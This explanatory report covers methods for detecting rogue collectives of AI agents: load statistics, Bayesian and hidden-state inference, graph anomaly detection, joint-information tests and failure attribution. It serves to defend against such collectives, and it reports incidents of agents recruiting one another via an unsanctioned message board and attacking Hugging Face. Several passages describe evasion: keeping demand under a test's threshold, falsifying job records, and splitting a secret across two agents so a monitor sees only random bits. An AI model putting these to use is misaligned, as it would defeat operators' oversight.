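A small rise in every agent's demand is easier to see in the total, but less so when the agents' normal loads are correlated, as with the 1,200 agents that checked a service for messages. To calculate the effect, let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' loads, and let each of n agents rise by d standard deviations. The total then rises by

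z = d√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

of its own standard deviations. If 400 agents each rise by 0.2 standard deviations, z is 4 when their normal loads are independent, but only 1.8 when the correlation is 0.01. Adding more agents hardly helps, because z can never exceed d/√ρ, which is 2 in this case. Nobody would notice a correlation of 0.01 between two agents, so the operator should measure how much the total normally varies instead of calculating it from individual agents.

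If a workload baseline reduces the correlation from 0.01 to 0.001, z recovers to 3.4.

Pooling is the wrong method when only a few agents change. Suppose demand from four of the 400 agents rises by three standard deviations each. Total demand then rises by only 0.6 of its own standard deviation, and a test with a limit of three standard deviations would take about two hours on average to detect the change. Testing each agent separately is quicker but needs a stricter limit. At three standard deviations, 400 tests would produce a false alarm about every two minutes. A limit of 4.5 standard deviations reduces the false alarm rate for the whole group to that of a single test at three, and still detects one of the four agents in about four minutes. An operator who can't predict how many agents will change needs both kinds of test.

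Comparing each agent with its peers removes the effects of shared causes without measuring them. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a system that finds faulty machines this way during the training of language models, where healthy machines work in step and have similar readings. Agents with different tasks are less alike, which makes the comparison less reliable. A larger problem is that peer comparison would miss a rogue collective that had recruited every agent, because a change that affects all the agents equally doesn't make any of them stand out.

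### From a flag to a probability

Suppose one run in 1,000 is rogue, and a detector flags 95% of rogue runs and 1% of normal ones. Among 100,000 runs, it flags 95 of the 100 rogue runs and 999 of the 99,900 normal ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged runs, or 8.7%, are therefore rogue. Most flags come from normal runs, even though the detector flags only 1% of them, because normal runs are 999 times as common as rogue ones.

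Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easy to repeat. The odds that a run is rogue, after a flag, are the odds before it multiplied by

P(flag if rogue) / P(flag if normal)

Here the ratio is 0.95/0.01, or 95. The odds start at 1 to 999, and the first flag raises them to 95 to 999. A second, independent flag with the same ratio raises them to about 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

A second detector's flag adds its full weight as evidence only if normal runs that trigger the first detector are no more likely than other normal runs to trigger the second. This is seldom true of resource demand, because a difficult task raises token use, processor time and service calls together, and a backup raises both storage writes and network traffic. The table shows how quickly the second flag loses its value.

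| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second repeats | Probability of a rogue run after both flags |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 90% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 15% |

An operator can measure this overlap on ordinary runs before anything goes wrong.

Detectors also tend to miss the same failures. Of the 1,002 inserted failures in Dubey's data, two detectors both caught 372, one alone caught 273, the other alone caught 57, and neither caught 300. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 204. So when a second detector also raises no flag, that is weaker reassurance than the detectors' separate success rates suggest.

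The example's detector is also better than most. Dubey's monitor has a 54% detection rate and a 17% false alarm rate, so a flag from it multiplies the odds that a run is rogue by only about three. If one run in 1,000 were rogue, a flagged run would have about a 0.3% chance of being rogue.

The starting odds matter as much as the detector, and they change when agents recruit one another. At most about 6% of the agents OpenAI launched in July 2026 used the board. At 6%, one flag from the detector in the example would have meant an 86% chance that the agent was on the board. Operators should therefore take the next flag more seriously after a confirmed case of agents recruiting others, but operators at OpenAI did not do so after May.

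Even a low probability that a run is rogue can justify stopping it. Stopping is worthwhile if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, where p is that probability, L is the loss from letting a rogue run continue, and C is the loss from stopping a normal one. When p is 8.7%, L must be more than 10.5 times C.

Operators can also lower C by suspending an agent instead of killing it, as with the "stay-awake" signal. Zheng and colleagues note that Linux can freeze a group of processes and resume them later. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) recommends limiting how fast an agent can take certain actions, and pausing or slowing it after a suspicious series of actions, so that administrators have time to step in. A sensible policy might slow an agent after one flag and freeze it after a second flag from a different kind of evidence.

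### Inferring a hidden state

A hidden Markov model allows an agent to switch between normal and rogue, whereas multiplying odds flag by flag treats it as permanently one or the other. The model assumes that the agent is always in one of a few states that the operator cannot observe, that each state makes some readings more likely than others, and that the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one.

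In a simple example, an agent is either normal or rogue. Each minute, a normal agent turns rogue with probability 1%, and a rogue agent returns to normal with probability 5%. A normal agent gives a high reading 10% of the time and a rogue agent 70% of the time. The operator initially assigns a 1% probability to the agent being rogue.

Each minute takes two calculations. The operator first allows for a possible change of state:

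p′ = 0.95p + 0.01(1 − p)

This raises a probability of 1% to 1.94%. The operator then applies Bayes' rule to the new reading. A high reading multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.1 = 7, and a low one by 0.3/0.9 = 1/3.

| Minute | Reading | Probability of the rogue state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 12% |
| 2 | High | 50% |
| 3 | High | 87% |
| 4 | Low | 61% |
| 5 | High | 91% |

One low reading does not rule out that the agent is rogue, because rogue agents also have minutes of low demand. The calculation also allows for the agent turning rogue later, which keeps the probability from falling too low. After a long run of low readings, the probability settles near 0.5%, so a few minutes of high readings can still make the agent suspect. Similarly, the floor of zero in the cumulative-sum test prevents months of low demand from offsetting a new rise.

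The model gives a probability, which an operator can use directly in the decision rule above. With the full record, it can also revise earlier estimates and suggest when the rogue period began. However, someone has to supply all its parameters. An operator can estimate normal behaviour from ordinary records, but there are few examples of rogue behaviour to learn from, and the next case may not resemble them. Page's test needs only the normal mean and the size of change worth detecting, so it is the safer choice when rogue agents are rare.

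### The KYA score

Another approach combines several kinds of misbehaviour in one score. Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, presents open-source software for supervising agents, whose name stands for "Know Your Agents". It counts events such as attempts to use a tool outside the agent's permitted list and leaks of protected data, normally over 24 hours, and calculates

rogue score = min(50, sum of w × log₂(1 + c))

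where c is the number of events of one kind and w is the weight of that kind. The logarithm reduces the effect of repetition. The first event adds w to the score, but the score gains a second w only when the count reaches three, and a third when it reaches seven.

According to Quadri, the formula rewards breadth over depth, so an agent with one out-of-scope tool call and one leak of personal data ranks above an agent with ten out-of-scope calls. With equal weights of 1, however, the formula gives the opposite order, because the first agent scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores log₂(11) ≈ 3.46. One event of each kind scores higher than two events of a single kind, but the same as three.

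The claim can still be true here if leaks weigh at least 2.46 times as much as out-of-scope calls. Quadri introduces the formula without giving values for its weights, though the software's code is public. The closest published numbers are from a separate trust score in the same software, which starts at 50 and loses 3 points for each out-of-scope call and 10 for each data leak. The software's download page, Veldt Labs' *veldt-kya*, also lists deductions of 7 for a policy violation and 5 for a hallucination. The table uses 3 and 10 as the weights for out-of-scope calls and leaks in the rogue-score formula.

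| Events in 24 hours | Equal weights of 1 | Weights of 3 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One out-of-scope call and one leak | 2 | 13 |
| Ten out-of-scope calls | 3.5 | 10.4 |
| Ten leaks | 3.5 | 34.6 |

With these borrowed weights, Quadri's example gives the claimed result only because a leak is weighted so heavily. Ten leaks still score far more than one event of each kind. The trust score has no logarithm, so it ranks the example's two agents in the opposite order. Ten out-of-scope calls lower it by 30 points, while one such call plus one leak lowers it by 13.

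The formula does favour variety when the total number of events is the same. With equal weights, ten events split evenly between two kinds score 5.2, compared with 3.5 for ten of one kind. This property is reasonable but weaker than the one Quadri describes.

A more serious limitation is that the score uses raw counts, so an agent that makes ten out-of-scope calls while completing 10,000 jobs scores the same as one that makes ten while completing ten. The score is also not a probability, and Quadri acknowledges that the software's weights rest on expert judgement and have not been calibrated against real incidents. In a test with 1,200 attack prompts, the software blocked or flagged 89%, which measures how well it recognises attacks. To apply Bayes' rule to the rogue score, an operator would also need to know how often normal agents reach the same value.

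### Slow drift

The same software also sends an alert when events per minute exceed the average of the past hour by a chosen factor. This average adjusts to changes in demand, so it can also rise with a rogue group's activity. If a rate grows by 1% per minute, it stays at about 1.33 times the average of the preceding hour. An alert set at twice the average would not go off, even though the rate would reach nearly 1,300 times its starting value after 12 hours.

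A second baseline that stays fixed would catch the same growth after 70 minutes, when demand passes twice that baseline. Legitimate growth will eventually trigger this alarm too, so the baseline should measure demand per finished job, and a person should approve each change to it.

Someone also has to check that the reference period contains no rogue behaviour. A baseline for OpenAI's package store built from June 2026 traffic would have included the first message board as normal activity. Dubey's monitors needed a new baseline for each model, so rogue behaviour could enter the baseline whenever the model changes.

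Dubey found that every monitor that looked for surprises step by step missed slow changes in an agent's goal. Checking whether a run stayed consistent with its own earlier course helped a little. Abrupt changes were much easier to detect, with rates of 66% to 86% in four of five sets of runs.

### Agents that keep their demand normal

An agent that knows the test can try to keep its demand too low to trigger it. With a mean of 100 and k = 5, an agent that holds its demand at 104 adds −1 to the sum every minute, so S never rises above zero. If 1,200 agents did this, their combined extra demand would equal the normal demand of 48 agents. The mining program that limited itself to half the processor used a crude version of this method.

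However, demand that never varies is also unusual. Normal readings in this example have a standard deviation of 10, so a test for too little variation would soon flag an agent that always uses 104. To avoid both tests, the agent has to imitate ordinary fluctuations. It can then do less extra work, because fluctuating demand with a mean of 104 triggers the cumulative-sum test after about an hour on average.

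An agent can also keep its total demand unchanged by neglecting its assigned work. If it diverts a tenth of its resources from that work, its demand per finished job rises by 11%. An operator who tracks finished jobs will see this increase, unless the agent also falsifies the record of them.

Agents cannot lower their chances of being picked for random inspection by using fewer resources. If staff read 1% of runs chosen at random, they have a 63% chance of including at least one member of a group of 100 agents and a 95% chance with a group of 300. Staff still have to recognise what they are reading and report it.

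## How to find the responsible agents from their messages and uncertainty

When a load alarm goes off on a service that 1,200 agents use, any one of them could be responsible, or any of the 719,400 possible pairs. Ordinary logs may not narrow the search. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to keep agents running reliably, gives the example of an agent moving a medical appointment. It is told to keep the old appointment until it has confirmed a new one, but it cancels the old one first and then finds no free slot. Every call it makes returns a success code, so a conventional log monitor has nothing to flag.

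The survey divides the work into monitoring, anomaly detection, root-cause localisation, and resolution. The table uses these categories to classify four methods that could narrow the search for the responsible agents.

| Method | Input | Output | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty monitoring | Probabilities of an agent's possible choices | Chance that the task will succeed | Detection |
| Graph anomaly detection | Who contacts whom, and how often | Unusual agents and links | Detection and localisation |
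| Joint-information tests | Actions of several agents over time | Groups whose actions depend on one another | Detection |
| Failure attribution | Full log of a failed run | The agent and step to blame | Localisation |

Most research in this area concerns mistakes made by a single agent. Wang and colleagues analysed two collections of failures and found that faulty reasoning inside a single agent accounted for between 47% and 64% of the cases. An operator who suspects a rogue collective is looking for failures that arise between agents, which are less studied.

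### Uncertainty before an action

A language model gives every possible next word a probability before it chooses one. When an agent has to name one of four suspects, these probabilities show how sure it is. Entropy summarises them in one number:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p, which is large when the outcome is unlikely. Entropy is the average surprise, and varentropy is the variance of the surprise.

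| Probabilities of the four suspects | Entropy (bits) | Varentropy |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 81%, and about 6.3% for each of the others | 1.00 | 2.1 |
| 25% each | 2.00 | 0 |

The second and third agents have the same entropy but different varentropy. One is undecided between two suspects, while the other clearly favours one.

Barbi and colleagues built their monitors from these two measures and kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme surprises dominate. The monitors are meant to catch confused agents, not hostile ones. Each monitor calculates all three measures wherever the agent writes a suspect's number and keeps the highest value of each. A small classifier, trained on games whose outcome is known, combines some of these values with the turn number to estimate the game's chance of success. If the estimate falls below a threshold,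 the monitor resets the game before the agent acts.

They tested the monitors in two versions of their detective game, WhoDunitEnv, and in a fishing simulation called GovSim. In one version of the game, all agents have equal roles. In the other, one agent knows what the culprit looks like but nothing about the suspects, and its partner can describe all ten suspects but doesn't know which is guilty. The first agent questions its partner and eventually makes an accusation. In GovSim, agents share a stock of fish that doubles each round, up to its original size, unless they catch too many. A reset restarts the whole detective game, but in GovSim it only repeats the last discussion, because the agents can't put the fish back.

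The table shows the gains when each monitor could trigger one reset.

| Environment | Measure | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Detective game, different roles | Games solved | GPT-4o 6.1, Llama-3.1-70B 10.6, Qwen-2.5-72B 10.3 |
| Detective game, equal roles | Games solved | GPT-4o 4.1, Llama-3.1-70B 7.0, Qwen-2.5-72B 4.5 |
| Fishing | Runs in which the stock survived | Qwen-1.5-110B 20.0, GPT-4o 0 (it already survived every time) |
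| Fishing | Share of the sustainable catch | Qwen-1.5-110B −0.6, GPT-4o 6.9 |

The gain of 20 points is the least certain, because it means that the fish survived in 11 of 20 runs instead of 7.

Part of the benefit comes from getting a second try. With different roles, Qwen solved 59.8% of games without a monitor, 62.5% with random resets and 70.1% with the monitor. With equal roles, the figures were 61.5%, 64.2% and 66.1%, so random resets alone produced more than half of the monitor's gain. Resets also made games longer. With different roles, games with one reset allowed took about 1.6 times as many turns on average.

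The agent that triggers an uncertainty alarm may not be the responsible one, because a mistake that another agent made several turns earlier may have misled it. When Barbi and colleagues repeated only the step of the agent that had triggered the alarm and left the conversation unchanged, Qwen solved 56.6% of games, slightly fewer than with no monitor. This was presumably because the false or confusing messages stayed in the conversation and misled the agent again.

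In a review of 50 alarms, 24 followed a false statement in the conversation. In another 14, an agent kept asking about the same suspect, lost track of its role or forgot something it had been told. The remaining 12 had no visible cause. With GPT-4o, a fifth of games failed without any alarm.

These monitors learn from labelled games, including failed ones, but few operators have a collection of failures. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, avoid this problem by using only successful runs. They record the model's activations, the thousands of internal numbers it computes before each action, and calculate the mean and standard deviation of each number over those runs. A new step's score is the typical distance of its activations from those means, in standard deviations. A run's score is the highest score among its steps.

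They tested this on 660 runs in which an agent served simulated airline or shop customers. Most failures were silent, meaning the agent gave up and replied politely without any error. The table gives each method's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
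| Repeated cycles of actions | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Rare links in the graph of actions | 0.619 |
| A language model's verdict | 0.433 |

The language model called 99% of the runs failures. Activations did best, but counting steps came fairly close and needs no access to the model's internals. On a set of failures with no obvious sign, not even a tool error, the score for activations fell to 0.624. Naagarajan and Streif also report that most flagged runs are false alarms when failures are rare. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, only a quarter of flagged runs are real failures if 5% of all runs fail, and only 6% are if 1% fail. They recommend using the scores to decide which runs people should read first.

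### Unusual patterns of messages

A group of agents that starts to organise should change the interaction graph even if each of its messages looks harmless. GUARDIAN, one of two graph-based detectors that Wang and colleagues describe, looks for such changes by compressing the graph into a much smaller set of numbers, rebuilding it from them and comparing the result with the original. Compression preserves regular patterns and loses exceptions, so a poorly rebuilt part of the graph is suspicious. GUARDIAN was designed as an alternative to majority votes among agents, which ignore how the agents depend on one another.

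GUARDIAN uses trained networks to compress and rebuild the graph, but a much cruder method shows the principle. Suppose three workers send messages to a planner, a tester and an archive, and the compressed version keeps only the total number of messages for each sender and each receiver. The method then rebuilds the count for each link by multiplying the sender's total by the receiver's total and dividing by the total for the whole system.

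| Sender | To planner | To tester | To archive | Rebuilt values | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 50, 25, 25 | 350 |
| Worker 2 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 50, 25, 25 | 350 |
| Worker 3 | 30 | 15 | 55 | 50, 25, 25 | 1,400 |

Worker 3 sent 100 messages, the same number as each of the others, so a count of messages per agent would not have flagged it. Its error is four times as large as theirs, and the largest share comes from its link to the archive, so the operator should start by reading the messages on that link. Worker 3 may still not be responsible, for example if the planner told it to save more of its results.

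Now suppose all three workers send 55 messages to the archive, 30 to the planner and 15 to the tester. The three rows are identical, so the totals reproduce them exactly and every error is zero. Comparing peers can't reveal a change they have all made, so detecting it would require an older, clean record.

SentinelAgent, the survey's other example, checks the system in three layers, from the whole graph down to the details. This saves work in a large system because the operator examines individual links only when a higher layer looks abnormal. But a handful of agents among 1,200 may not change the whole graph enough to trigger a closer check, just as they may not change total load enough to be noticed.

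For the cycle and rare-link results in the previous table, Naagarajan and Streif rebuilt detectors of this general kind. Both detectors did worse than counting steps. An agent that gives up early does not repeat anything or follow a strange path, so its graph looks much like that of a successful run. However, these tests provide little evidence about rogue collectives, because they used graphs of one agent's actions rather than of messages between agents. A group that builds a message board should leave more of a pattern than an agent that quits.

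### Information that agents carry only jointly

Suppose two agents try to smuggle a secret past a monitor that inspects each agent's messages. For each bit of the secret, agent A sends a random bit, and agent B sends 0 if A's bit equals the secret bit and 1 if it doesn't.

| Secret bit | A sends | B sends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the secret is as likely to be 0 as 1, all four rows are equally likely. Each agent's messages alone look like coin tosses and reveal nothing about the secret. The two agents' bits agree exactly half the time, so they are uncorrelated, but anyone who receives both bits can work out the secret.

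Mutual information measures this. It is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given X)

Here A's bit gives 0 bits of information about the secret, B's bit gives 0, and the two together give 1. A simple measure of what agents carry only jointly subtracts the separate amounts from the joint one:

synergy = I(A and B; secret) − I(A; secret) − I(B; secret)

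In this example synergy is +1. If both agents sent the secret openly, each would give 1 bit and the pair would still give only 1, so synergy would be −1. Synergy is positive when the agents complement each other and negative when they repeat each other. Real agents may do both, and the two effects then partly cancel. In work from 2025, Christoph Riedl looked for information carried jointly in groups of language-model agents.

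Correlation alone can miss coordination, and it can also suggest coordination that doesn't exist. Suppose two agents have the same instructions, and the wording makes each agent save its notes in the first of two files 80% of the time. In 200 runs, the agents pick the same file 70% of the time. Two independent agents with this preference would agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of runs, so 70% is unremarkable, though 90% would need another explanation. An analyst who expected agreement in only half the runs would find 70% too high by 5.7 standard errors and could wrongly infer coordination.

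An analyst who doesn't know the agents' preferences can shuffle the records, pairing A's choice in one run with B's choice in a different run of the same task. Any agreement that remains after the shuffle comes from what all the runs have in common, such as the model, the prompt or the task. If the agreement disappears, something specific to each run must have produced it, which might be a message or an event that both agents noticed, such as an outage.

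Cutting the suspected connection gives better evidence than any calculation on existing records. Abrahamsson and colleagues did this by giving each agent a private store, and the successful pairs disappeared.

Synergy doesn't prove that agents coordinate either. Suppose a server fails only when A and B both send it a large job, and each does so half the time, independently. Each agent's behaviour gives 0.31 bits of information about the failure and the two together give 0.81, so synergy is about +0.19. The server combined their actions, and the agents may have no information about each other. The test has therefore detected a harmful interaction that neither agent intended. This is still useful because tests of single components miss this kind of fault.

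The test needs a lot of data. If each of two agents can take ten different actions, there are 100 combinations, and even with 1,000 recorded steps the test will show about 0.07 bits of joint information about a yes-or-no outcome when there is none. Shuffling shows how much of the result is due to chance. The number of tests is a bigger obstacle. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate on all 719,400 pairs of 1,200 agents would flag about 7,200 innocent pairs, and there are 287 million groups of three. An operator would probably first have to use the graph or the load records to choose a few dozen agents to test.

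### Tracing blame after a failure

After a run has failed, an investigator can look for the action that caused it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t, replace it with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone and let the later ones follow correctly. The mistake is decisive if

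Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one gets the blame.

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 teams of agents in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours marking the responsible agent and step for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled these by discussion.

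The study then tested three ways of using language models for the same task. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds. In binary search, it picks the half of the log that contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step remains. The table gives the share of correct answers for GPT-4o, averaged over tests where the model was given the right answer to the team's task and tests where it wasn't. The last two rows show newer methods, with figures from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

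| Method | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| All-at-once | 54.3% | 4.4% | 52.7% | 13.0% |
| Step-by-step | 33.6% | 7.9% | 30.6% | 20.4% |
| Binary search | 44.0% | 6.9% | 37.1% | 20.3% |
| ECHO | 67.9% | 26.8% | 67.2% | 27.2% |
| SDBL | 68.5% | 27.8% | 63.5% | 39.7% |

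The 2025 study's main results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% in identifying the right step. The step accuracy is hardly better than guessing, which would average 11.6% over the two kinds of team. The newer methods identify the right agent about two-thirds of the time and the right step about one-third of the time. This comparison is approximate because the newer paper's figures for the older methods differ slightly from those originally reported.

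Accuracy also fell as logs got longer. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the hand-built team's logs by length, all three methods almost always missed the right step in the longest group, which had 93 to 130 steps. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left over 70,000 messages and files.

Errors in single cases matter less when an operator has many failures to compare. For the hand-built team, all three methods attributed the most failures to the web-browsing agent, as the experts did. An operator could therefore use them to decide which agent to repair, but should be careful about using them to decide which agent to shut down after one incident.

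Some high scores reflect how researchers label failures rather than how well a method finds them. In most of the failed customer-service runs that Naagarajan and Streif studied, the agent gave up, and researchers by convention blame the step where it did so. On three of their sets of runs, a rule that always blames the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. When they replayed 596 failures, only 11% contained a step that provably made the goal impossible to reach. On Who&When's hand-built team, always blaming the last step is right 12% of the time, more often than GPT-4o was with the all-at-once, step-by-step or binary search methods.

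In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found a different shortcut in tests where researchers insert the mistakes. In one set of 311 runs, a simple word-counting classifier that read each step in isolation found the inserted mistake every time, while GPT-4.1, reading the whole run, found it in 59%. The way the researchers inserted the mistake also made the agent's written reasoning stop right after it in all but one of these runs. Models trained on these labels scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the mistake, those models lost between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been trained on the labels, lost no more than nine.

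The most relevant result for groups comes from Aegis, a test with 600 conversations in which the task is to name all the faulty agents. On a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1, a fairly capable model, scored 50.0%, while blaming every agent scored 49.2%. GPT-4.1 named exactly the right agents in only 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent.

The definition of a decisive error also causes problems when many agents contribute to a failure. If two agents each delete the same file, correcting only one of the deletions doesn't save it, so neither agent seems to have caused the loss. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that everything after the correction goes right. But then the first agent gets all the blame, even though the second would have deleted the file anyway. An investigator who applied this rule to the attack on Hugging Face might blame only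 the agent that made the first mistake and overlook the hundreds that joined later.

Wang and colleagues suggest that datasets may list several causes for one failure largely because labelling is difficult, and that the earliest responsible step can serve as the root cause. That is reasonable when each mistake leads to the next. It seems wrong for the two deletions, and for the query tuner and the backup planner, where correcting either controller would have prevented the conflict and neither had made a mistake.

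It is also unclear how much a correct diagnosis helps. Wang and colleagues ran 32 small office tasks three times each, adding one stage of their scheme at a time. They inserted faults in 72 of the 96 runs. They counted a run as safe if the agent made no harmful changes, not even one it later reversed.

| Setting | Correct final result | Safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
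| Repair after failure | 99.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Plus detection during the run | 97.9% | 87.5% | 85.4% |
| Plus localisation of the cause | 100.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Detection during the run helped most, because it stopped agents before they did something irreversible. Localisation identified the right step in all 72 faulty runs but rescued only two more, a difference that could be due to chance. Its accuracy was far higher than the results on Who&When, probably because the tasks were short and the researchers had inserted the faults themselves.

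### Normal agents, hidden channels and shared models

A rogue collective may consist of agents that each look normal, communicate through a channel nobody monitors, and run the same model. The tests described above rarely included the first two conditions, so most of the answers in this table are inferences from how the methods work rather than test results.

| Method | Every agent looks normal | Messages bypass the monitored channel | All agents share one model |
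|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty monitoring | Usually fails | Can detect hesitation, but a reset leaves the hidden messages in place | Misses mistakes that all agents make confidently |
| Graph anomaly detection | Works if only some agents change their links | Fails unless the graph includes the channel | Little affected |
| Joint-information tests | Suited to this case | Works if the agents' actions are on record | Needs shuffled records for comparison |
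| Failure attribution | May find no wrong step | Tends to blame the agent that acted on a message, not its author | A judge running the same model may make the same mistake |

The tuner and the planner on their shared disk are a good test of the first column. Each has little uncertainty about its next action, so neither has high entropy. They exchange no messages, so a message graph would not link them. An investigator looking for the first wrong action would not find one. A joint-information test could work because the slowdown depends on both claims together, but only if someone had recorded both claims and the disk's speed in one place.

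To account for hidden channels, the operator can add every shared store to the graph. The unsanctioned board at OpenAI would then have appeared as a point with many unexpected links. To find out which agents influenced which, the operator also has to connect the agent that wrote each entry with the agents that later read it. This requires a log that identifies the agent behind each read and write. The store's own records at OpenAI could not reliably identify them because the agents shared a login. Giving every agent its own login takes little effort and makes all four methods more useful.

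Sharing a model weakens uncertainty monitoring most when the agents all make the same mistake. An agent can have very low entropy and still be wrong, and at OpenAI hundreds of agents held the same false belief about the scorer. A language model that judges the logs has a similar weakness if it is also the model under investigation, as GPT-5.6 Sol partly was in Wijk and colleagues' analysis. A judge from another developer might avoid that weakness but might still be inaccurate. In the customer-service tests, Naagarajan and Streif tried judges from two model families. On the runs where both were tested, both did worse than always blaming the last step.
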